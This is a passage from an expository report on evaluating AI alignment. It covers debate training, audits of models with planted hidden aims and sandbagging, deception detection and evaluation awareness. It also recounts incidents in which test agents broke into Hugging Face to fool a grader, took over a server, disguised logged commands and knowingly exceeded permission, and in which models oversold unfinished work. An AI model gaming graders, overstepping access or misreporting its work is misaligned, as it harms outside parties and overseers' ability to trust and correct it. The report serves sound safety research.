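This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it suggests that debate will work poorly when the judge can't check a critic's claim. A judge can work through a specific input that a critic says makes a program fail, but may have nothing to check when a critic says that a bridge won't last thirty years.

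Developers might also train models through debate, which gives the models an incentive to learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it in that role when the judge rejected the answer. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

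This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe the longer argument. Kenton and colleagues could see this because they had an answer key, which they used to measure results but not to train the debaters. A developer training a model to judge what is "safe enough" would have no answer key and would see only the rewards.

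## Experiments with misalignment planted on purpose

Kenton and colleagues could tell that their model was fooling the judge because they had an answer key, but someone auditing a model for misalignment usually doesn't have one. If she examines the county's assistant for a month and finds no misalignment, there may be none, or she may have missed it.

Researchers can know the right answer in advance by planting a fault themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it. If they include some sound models, they can also count false alarms. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends such exercises because an ordinary audit can't rule out serious problems that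 it missed.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an aim based on a known weakness in chatbot training. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. If the reward model is biased, for example by scoring answers higher when they recommend films, the chatbot can earn more reward without becoming more useful. The researchers wanted a model that would exploit such biases and hide that it was doing so.

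Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training, which several of them had worked on, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to resist questions about its aim. The replicated model told a user that July has 31.0 days, because one of the supposed biases favours needless decimals. It also exploited biases the researchers had left out of the second stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

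*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams of people investigated the original model and three discovered its aim. The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages. This comparison favours fuller access, but it includes only one team with outside access. It also doesn't show that the three teams succeeded by reading the weights, because the training documents described the biases openly.

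Auditors found some information about the biases from outside the model, using only its text. This information appeared in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a passage about an assistant that was behaving strangely. With the first method, an auditor who drew 100 independent samples would have a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing sample, though she would still have to recognise it. Both methods require more control over the input format than an ordinary chat window gives.

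Neither method worked on the replication, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, after the researchers trained it to conceal its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can try to interpret. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether this feature would have led an auditing team to the concealed aim.

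### Audits that include sound models

Marks and colleagues gave their teams a single model, which had a fault, so nobody could measure how often the same teams would have judged a sound model faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added sound models. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers verify that the ability was still there. The other three models performed normally but had odd habits, such as using many double negatives.

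The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three sound models, partly because their harmless habits looked suspicious. A model the team accused was therefore more likely to be sound than one it cleared.

The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers returned to full performance, and the team caught the one it had missed. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The probes had given better evidence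 than the outside methods because they indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tasks, though they also raised false alarms. One blue team and five models are too few to estimate any method's error rate reliably.

An easier audit went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, prepared five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work but not to evade an audit. An AI agent called Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which studied the results. He identified all five correctly in under two hours, from behaviour alone. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model.

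Without the researcher, the agent would have exposed only the most flagrant saboteur, which was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and instead made it return empty results. The agent had usually noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but left it out of its overall reports on them. Their average scores looked no worse than those of the sound models, because many conversations with all five models contained some milder misbehaviour. The researcher identified these saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Two of the saboteurs did anything flagrant in fewer than 1% of ordinary coding tasks, so it is encouraging that the agent produced examples at all. But the result gives much less assurance about a model that tries to appear sound.

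### AI auditors and shared test sets

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI auditor to compare tools on 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations, or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either invented documents or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

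The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table gives some of the results. In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model produced varied inputs for the agent.

| Tools | Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Outside | 35.5% |
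| Chat, plus the model's continuations of unfinished texts | Outside | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages that the model writes in the user's place | Outside | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies whose first words the auditor supplies | Outside | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus Petri's summaries of test conversations | Outside | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus replies from a model steered towards honesty through its activations | Inside | 22.3% |

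No inside tool performed as well as the three best outside tools. On models with document training and the milder concealment training, adding an inside tool raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stricter concealment training, inside tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

Individual cases varied more than these averages suggest. One model expressed scepticism about proposed AI laws but not about other regulation. In one set of runs, the agent discovered this once in 16 attempts with chat alone, and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to the subject. Two of the outside tools led it to the answer 15 times. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. No inside tool helped the agent discover this, but when the model wrote messages in the user's place, it invented users who worked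 for Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

Even with the right evidence, the agent often failed to identify the fault. For example, an inside tool might point to the format of programming contests, and the agent would then ask general questions about code instead of checking whether the model was cheating on tests. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable auditor might use the same tools better, so the ranking could change.

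The 58.0% in *AuditBench* is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models have a planted fault and the agent always makes ten guesses. This is an important gap, and the design in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) would fill it. The researchers altered five models and paired each with a control trained on the same questions but with sound answers. One altered model answers practical questions without mentioning a danger the user has described, and does so only when its instructions suggest little oversight. This model closely resembles the imagined county assistant that does not mention cracks.

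A later audit, *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), studied 163 altered versions of a smaller Llama model. Each had one of three medical biases, such as choosing a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. Whether inside tools helped depended on the bias. All three tools tested helped the auditor find a racial bias, but one of them, steering the model towards honesty, made the auditor worse at finding an age bias. Without inside tools, the auditor tended to do better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

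### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Methods that find planted faults are useful only if they also find faults that arise by accident. The case that they do is strongest for the aim that Marks and colleagues planted, because real reward models have biases, and real chatbots learn to flatter users partly as a result. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also report that methods from the game informed later audits of models that Anthropic released.

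Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of narrow training, which can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. A natural fault may be more diffuse. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters. The researchers used seven methods to plant harmless quirks in small models, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Tools that examine a model's internals still did far better on some versions than on others. They often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

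Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a red team trains the misbehaviour directly into the model, so the model never has to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might read it. A model that had developed a plan to sandbag might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, though it might also resist investigation more cleverly than a model with a trained habit.

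Careless training can also damage a model, which complicates these experiments. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that their written reasoning looked much less natural than the original model's. One of these models produced no explanation when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor could not have relied on asking it. They also reanalysed 19 of the models with harmless quirks. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more its quirk showed up through the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. But among the medical models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less.

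Researchers can't correct a detection rate from planted faults to estimate the rate for natural ones, because they don't know whether it is too high or too low. There is no reason to trust a method that misses crude planted faults. Even when a method finds them, researchers don't know how hard the test was, but the method is more credible if it also works on faults planted in quite different ways.

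### Labelling a model as deceptive

A researcher who has trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice knows that it has this fault, but not whether it is trying to deceive Alice. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that we lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some result.

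A scale adapted from one that biologists use for animals distinguishes passive, conditioned and strategic deception. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body looks like a twig whatever it does. Conditioned deception can be instinctive, as when an opossum responds to a threat by playing dead, or learned, as when a dog whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. A poker player's bluff is strategic, because she bases it on what she expects her opponent to believe and would act differently if she expected something else.

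To tell a habit from a strategy, a tester has to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The county could test an assistant that omits cracks by telling it that the engineer already has photographs of them. If the assistant wanted to mislead her, it would then have little reason to leave the cracks out, but if it omits them from habit, it would probably continue. The distinction matters because developers can often measure and correct a habit such as flattery with their usual methods, but a strategic deceiver might undermine the measurement.

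Role-play causes a different labelling error. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a guard at a secret facility who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the guard's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, and then assured the president that all was well. MASK counts this as a lie, but if Gemini was playing a role, it was no more lying than an actor who says false things on stage. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such prompts was likely to have, it often suggested AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so its answers don't prove that it saw the scene as fiction while playing it.

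Some apparent lies are clumsy attempts to follow instructions. The researchers asked Gemma 3 a dangerous question and told it to answer with a single letter. It gave a wrong letter, then often explained that it had done this on purpose to frustrate the user. A test that compared the letter with the model's usual answer would classify it as deceptive, but a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain that the answer was deliberately wrong.

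A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very difficult to convince otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The claim "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake that the evaluator's prompt caused, even though an evaluator who knows that the model is Gemini, and has heard it say so elsewhere, would call it a lie.

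### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five remedies, and think all of them useful but none sufficient.

Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, regardless of what it intends by them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a model that deceives must be able to make them. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes in context and decide whether a false line in a story counts. The authors call the approach potentially promising but expect most of the same difficulties.

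Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, its response can be labelled deceptive with little doubt. The authors accept such labels for current models, since the most sophisticated deception they know of involves written reasoning. But labelling everything else honest would mislabel any deception that the model didn't write down. A detector that merely reacted to words about deception would score perfectly on these labels, yet it might be useless on a future model that could plan without writing.

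Researchers can plant a belief or a habit of lying in a model so that they know in advance what a test should find. One research team began its project hopeful about this method but came to think that such training mostly shapes what a model does, which leaves open whether the model lies strategically or by reflex. A planted belief may also fail to take hold, and researchers have to check for it by the same methods they use for any other belief. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, its answers can't confirm that the planting worked. The team still considers the method promising where a belief affects what the model does as well as what it says.

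Researchers could study deception that arises in real work. When an agent edits files or runs programs, its actions can contradict its statements, which is better evidence than two conflicting answers in a conversation. But natural cases have more possible explanations, and many may be reflexes learned in training. In 2025, the authors thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings. They still recommended studying and preventing the behaviour, because it can do harm whatever its cause.

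The last remedy is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also recognises strategic deception. The authors object that nobody could tell whether this had worked without trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test the detector on, though they don't claim that it will fail.

### Inside evidence that depends on behaviour

Evidence from inside a model is less independent of the model's behaviour than it seems. To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples labelled "deceptive" and "honest", and they mostly base these labels on what the model said or did. If they mislabel role-play as deception, a probe that matches the labels perfectly may be detecting role-play. The probe will then make the same errors as the evaluator, and she may take their agreement as confirmation.

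There may be a way out of this circle. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched touch, and later trusted them over touch because different thermometers gave matching readings and those readings predicted when water would freeze. People could likewise come to trust a probe if it predicted behaviour that wasn't used to train it. Better labels also help. In the sandbagging game, the password showed that a model could answer questions it had been getting wrong. This provided a firm label for underperformance that didn't depend on any view of the model's beliefs, but it didn't establish an intention to mislead.

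In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from inside a model may fail to persuade people even if it is sound. He imagines a well-supported tool that reports that an AI's proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Nobody can see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the report would persuade enough people to take a costly step such as withdrawing the system. He thinks that convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

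His claim is about persuasion, so it doesn't imply that inside evidence is false or useless. He suggests that a company's staff could act on it by taking more precautions, that researchers could use a good detector to study how to prevent misalignment, and that inside evidence could help explain a suspicious act. It could also lead to an input on which the model does something plainly bad. But the search has to be restrained, because a determined enough search might make any model look misaligned.

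Defenders of inside methods mostly reply that they always intended this last use. They expect to understand a mechanism, predict from it what the model will do, and then show people the behaviour. The agent that discovered the model's hostility to AI laws worked this way. It got the subject from a sparse autoencoder and then found the bias in the model's own answers. Some defenders add that inside evidence matters to anyone who wants to be right, whether or not it persuades the public. Others think behaviour has so far been less persuasive than Greenblatt supposes, because sceptics can always dispute what a model was trying to do. They think a clear view of the model's reasoning might settle such disputes.

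Both sides accept the result if examining a model's internals leads evaluators to bad behaviour that anyone can reproduce. They disagree when the model has done nothing recognisably wrong. In that case, an evaluator might have good reason to trust a probe's result and still be unable to convince anyone else.

### When a model recognises a test

A clean result from any of these audits is weaker evidence if the model detected the audit. One saboteur that Treutlein and colleagues trained produced reasoning about whether a request was real or a test, and about how good behaviour in a test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. Because this saboteur was planted, the example doesn't show that ordinary models reason this way, but it does show what evaluation awareness can look like in a model with hidden misalignment.

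Remarks about possibly being in a test also appear in transcripts from models without planted faults. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.7 reports them in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. That rate comes from one model in one set of tests, so it doesn't show how common such remarks are among current models in general. In another case, described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because remarks about being tested were so frequent that the results were unreliable.

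If a model mentions being tested in 9% of its tests, how much this weakens a clean result depends on how many other tests it recognised without saying so. Suppose an assistant passes 3,000 tests without a failure and mentions being tested in 270 of them. Discarding those leaves 2,730, and by the rule of three the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%. If the assistant also recognised another 1,230 tests without saying so, only 1,500 are informative and the limit is 0.20%. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit on its failure rate when it thinks nobody is checking, which is the situation the indistinguishability theorem describes.

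Even the first of these figures is valid only if the remaining tests are a fair sample of real use. They may not be, because a model is more likely to notice a test when the scenario is dramatic and offers a convenient opportunity to do something terrible. After the tests it noticed are discarded, the remaining 2,730 may include hardly any in which serious misconduct was possible.

A model can also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, an evaluator has to vary the awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which changing a model's activations made it act less as if it were being tested and more as it would in real use. If an assistant still reports every crack after such a change, an evaluator can be more confident in its clean record. However, the method requires access to the model's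 internals, and the false confessions of the models steered towards honesty showed that an intervention can create behaviour as well as uncover it. Probes meant to detect unspoken awareness need similar caution, because they may be responding to the format of a prompt.

Training a model against misconduct can make its test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a study of training meant to reduce scheming, conducted by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. It reports that covert misbehaviour became rarer but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by studying conversations with real users, but these contain no planted faults for her to find and count.

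## What deployed systems have shown

Once a county deploys its assistant, it can study the questions engineers actually ask, the answers they get and what happens next. But failures are hard to find among thousands of ordinary conversations.

### Failures that users react to

Users often show when a model has failed them, even if they don't say so. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for such reactions in past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Reasoning models, called AI judges, look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated. A judge then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence. Finally, the judges group their diagnoses to show which faults recur, without being told in advance which faults to expect.

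In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing all of their data. Without that complaint, a judge would have had trouble seeing that the code was wrong. In another case, ChatGPT said it would work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. Hours later, it said it couldn't do such work. A judge could find this fault without outside facts because ChatGPT had contradicted itself.

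OpenAI uses "misalignment" more broadly than section one does. When a user asked about an earthquake they had just felt, ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, described a different earthquake, and repeated its answer each time the user questioned it. The first reply may have been an honest factual error. OpenAI counts the case as misalignment because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes an instruction to consider uncertainty.

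Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. This makes the user's mood a useful clue, but it leaves a large gap. Suppose mood worsens in a fraction s of conversations, and those conversations are exactly twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. The share of all violations that occur in them is then

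2s / (1 + s).

If s is one in ten, the share is 18%. The other 82% of violations are in conversations the judges would never examine, however good they were at diagnosis.

OpenAI checked the judges in two ways. First, it compared their findings for three of its models with what people already knew about those models. The judges found that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched release notes and comments on social media. They show that the judges respond to real differences, but they don't show whether the judges can find faults that nobody has noticed yet, which are the ones most worth finding.

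Second, OpenAI tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. The judges rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to the experts', followed by those of o3, an older model, and then o1, the oldest of the three. GPT-5 was also best at finding real faults without raising false alarms.

Faults were more common in this test set than in ordinary traffic, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. Suppose a judge flags 80% of faulty conversations and 5% of sound ones. Its flags are correct 94% of the time if half of the conversations are faulty, but only 14% of the time if 1% are, and people have to sort through the incorrect ones. GPT-5 had also written some of the replies it was judging, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

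The judges sometimes found faults that the user seemed not to have noticed, but only after something in the conversation had drawn their attention. An engineer who is wrongly told that a bridge is safe will probably thank the assistant and leave, so the conversation contains no sign of the error. Flattery is even harder to find this way because it tends to improve the user's mood.

The person harmed may also be outside the conversation. One user had ChatGPT polish a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined this conversation because the user's message described the user's own distress. Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch, and a more cheerful message might have gone unnoticed.

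Users can also be annoyed when a model behaves well. A contractor who wants a false safety certificate will be frustrated if the assistant refuses to write one. The judge then has to work out whether the model failed the user or was right to refuse.

### Acts that other people notice

Some AI systems, called agents, can run programs and use other computers as well as write replies. If an agent does something it isn't permitted to do, it may leave traces on someone else's system, and the owner may notice.

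In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and they were not serving customers at the time. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is in public use. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

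Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had worked this out from traces on its own computers but did not yet know whose agents they were. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

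Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to unexpected activity by its own agents. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. These matches connected the two investigations, and neither company could have found them alone.

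The break-in was the most serious of several unauthorised acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for the earlier and later ones, which show how long each took to come to light:

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed | Delay | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another on an internal server | 12 May | A team at OpenAI, in late May | About two weeks | The team saw an agent using the messages |
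| Took administrator control of that server | 26 June | OpenAI's security staff, on 5 July | 9 days | Heavy use by agents had made the server fail |
| Broke into Hugging Face's computers | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days | Traces on Hugging Face's own systems |
| The same break-in, traced to its source | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days | Matching credentials and a server name |
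| Moved further into OpenAI's own networks | 13 July | OpenAI's security monitoring, on 19 July | 6 days | Unusual requests involving account permissions |

The first row shows that noticing an act isn't enough. One team had seen the messages in May, but the people who handled the server failure in July didn't know about them or understand them. Their repair happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. The agents had a new message board within about a day.

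OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the monitors may still miss a different one.

Anthropic also discovered break-ins by its models during tests. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that the company disclosed the break-ins on 30 July and that the tests dated back to April, so outsiders may have waited more than three months to learn about some of them.

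The Hugging Face case is weak evidence of how the same models behave with customers. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it while working on ExploitGym. When the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the attack rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means a failure rate measured in one setting can be wrong by a factor of 100 in another.

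### A known act with a disputed motive

By August, nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but people still disagreed about why. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them pass their test. In August, OpenAI also gave looking up solutions as a main reason.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with the messages the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of those agents had joined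 the attack.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden code. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve this way. The agents soon worked out how the test generated its codes, so they could produce the right code without solving the task. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the marker would also check how they obtained the code. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marker worked so they could fool it.

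The agents were wrong about the marker. OpenAI's version of it checked only the code, so they could have had full marks days earlier by submitting theirs. They also had a bad aim, since they were willing to break into another company's computers to deceive the marker. An observer who knew what the marker checked, but couldn't see the agents' reasoning, might have wrongly concluded that they weren't interested in marks at all.

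Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the marker, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
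| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two motives. When the classifier had to choose one main motive, it chose the marker for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators say these two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see an earlier attempt to learn how the marker had treated it. OpenAI also describes the mistaken belief about the marker and says it kept many agents going. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in which motive they put first.

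The classifications are uncertain too. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and didn't have time to check its work closely. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Some records were also unreliable because agents had learned to make the log show one command while they ran another. These substitutions appeared in about 7% of the records, though all the ones the investigators found were small trials.

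The evidence is stronger that the agents knew they were exceeding their permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A few agents refused to join, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to tell a human.

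The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could keep the answers out of reach. If they had misunderstood the marking, OpenAI could explain the rules. Neither change would stop an agent that joined because other agents asked it to.

An experiment might distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI could rerun the same tasks in a sealed copy of the network and tell half the agents, truthfully, that the marker checks only the code. If those agents stopped attacking, the false belief was probably the main cause. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI had also limited their work to certain dates and seven questions. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent researchers to study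 such questions after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Two readings of the same models

Most misbehaviour is less dramatic than a break-in. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, describes months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He says the models often oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't. He also says they sometimes cheat on very hard tasks and don't make this clear in their reports.

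For example, Greenblatt asked a model to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script produced errors, but the model reported only that the job was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. In another case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because nothing they tested had changed.

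Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded work for looking successful, particularly where it was hard to check, and that this left the models with a collection of bad habits. He doesn't think they are pursuing a hidden plan. He also says that he often leaves them to work alone on tasks near the limit of their ability, which is unusual, and that people who supervise them closely on ordinary programming will probably see less of this behavior.

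Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he relies mainly on automated audits. One AI agent puts the model in a difficult situation, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the conversation. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and Opus 4.5 was the best of them. Leike says that other tests and the impressions of researchers and users are all consistent with this.

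Leike also considers whether the models had simply become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used evidence from inside the models to estimate the effect. They found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 identify situations as possible tests. The final model was less likely to recognise tests and was also less misaligned. He concludes that the effect was small compared with the improvement, though he doesn't claim this for other companies' models. He calls the audits very imperfect and thinks they will be harder to rely on when people can no longer understand what a model is doing.

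Greenblatt and Leike disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Leike claims models have improved, while Greenblatt claims they still behave badly. A model that used to hide problems in half of its reports and now hides them in a quarter would fit both claims. Greenblatt and Leike also look at different situations. A model can refuse to help criminals in every audit and still exaggerate what it has done after eight hours of programming.

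They disagree about how far to trust the measurements. Greenblatt argues that misbehaviour is most common near the limit of what a model can do, and that this limit moves as models improve. A fixed set of tests gets easier for each new model, so scores can rise even if newer models behave just as badly on the hardest work people give them. He adds that companies train against the tests they have and have commercial reasons to describe their models favourably.

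Leike could reply that one person's experience can't show a trend. Greenblatt's work changed around the time he switched to Opus 4.6, which he says makes it hard to compare the two models. He also doesn't say how many tasks went well. An audit can give two models the same tasks, which ordinary use rarely does.

The Hugging Face break-in fits Greenblatt's observation that models cheat on very hard tasks, but it doesn't settle the matter because it involved models from a company other than Anthropic, with reduced safeguards. Leike was writing in January, before the break-in. Both men's evidence is mostly about models that Anthropic has since replaced.

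### Hiding a fault or failing to see it

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog asked how anyone can tell whether a model is misrepresenting its work or is unable to assess that work. If a model can't detect a gap in its work, its report of success is an honest mistake. Leaving a gap it has detected out of the report is dishonest, and a model that does this regularly has a disposition its developers didn't intend.

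Greenblatt's main evidence is that when he asked the model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. He takes this as a sign that the model may have known at some level that the work was incomplete. But the question might have caused it to check its work for the first time. He also notes that models sometimes treat a request to look for problems as a hint that problems exist.

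An evaluator can check whether the question itself prompts the admissions by also asking it about finished work. Suppose a model admits to gaps in 90% of its unfinished jobs. If it also reports gaps in 85% of its finished jobs, it is mostly responding to the question, and its admissions are weak evidence of what it knew. If it reports gaps in only 5% of its finished jobs, it can tell finished work from unfinished work. The evaluator would then know that the model can judge its work, but not whether it had done so before being asked.

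The direction of the errors provides more evidence. A model that is just bad at judging its work should sometimes report a failure when it has succeeded, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its own work. The evaluator could also show the model the same work in two separate conversations, describing it as the model's own in one and as someone else's in the other. If the model misses a fault only when the work is described as its own, the problem isn't a lack of skill. This wouldn't prove dishonesty, since people can sincerely overrate their own work, but it would show a bias that developers could measure and train against.

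The failed script needs less interpretation. The model had received the error messages, and when Greenblatt asked about the machines, it could report that the script had failed. It may not have identified the errors as important, but that explanation becomes less plausible each time a model leaves out something similar. A county can check its assistant for the same pattern. If the assistant's summary omits a crack mentioned in an inspection report, the county can ask what the report says about cracks. If the assistant answers correctly, it had processed the passage and could interpret it.

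### A fault found before release

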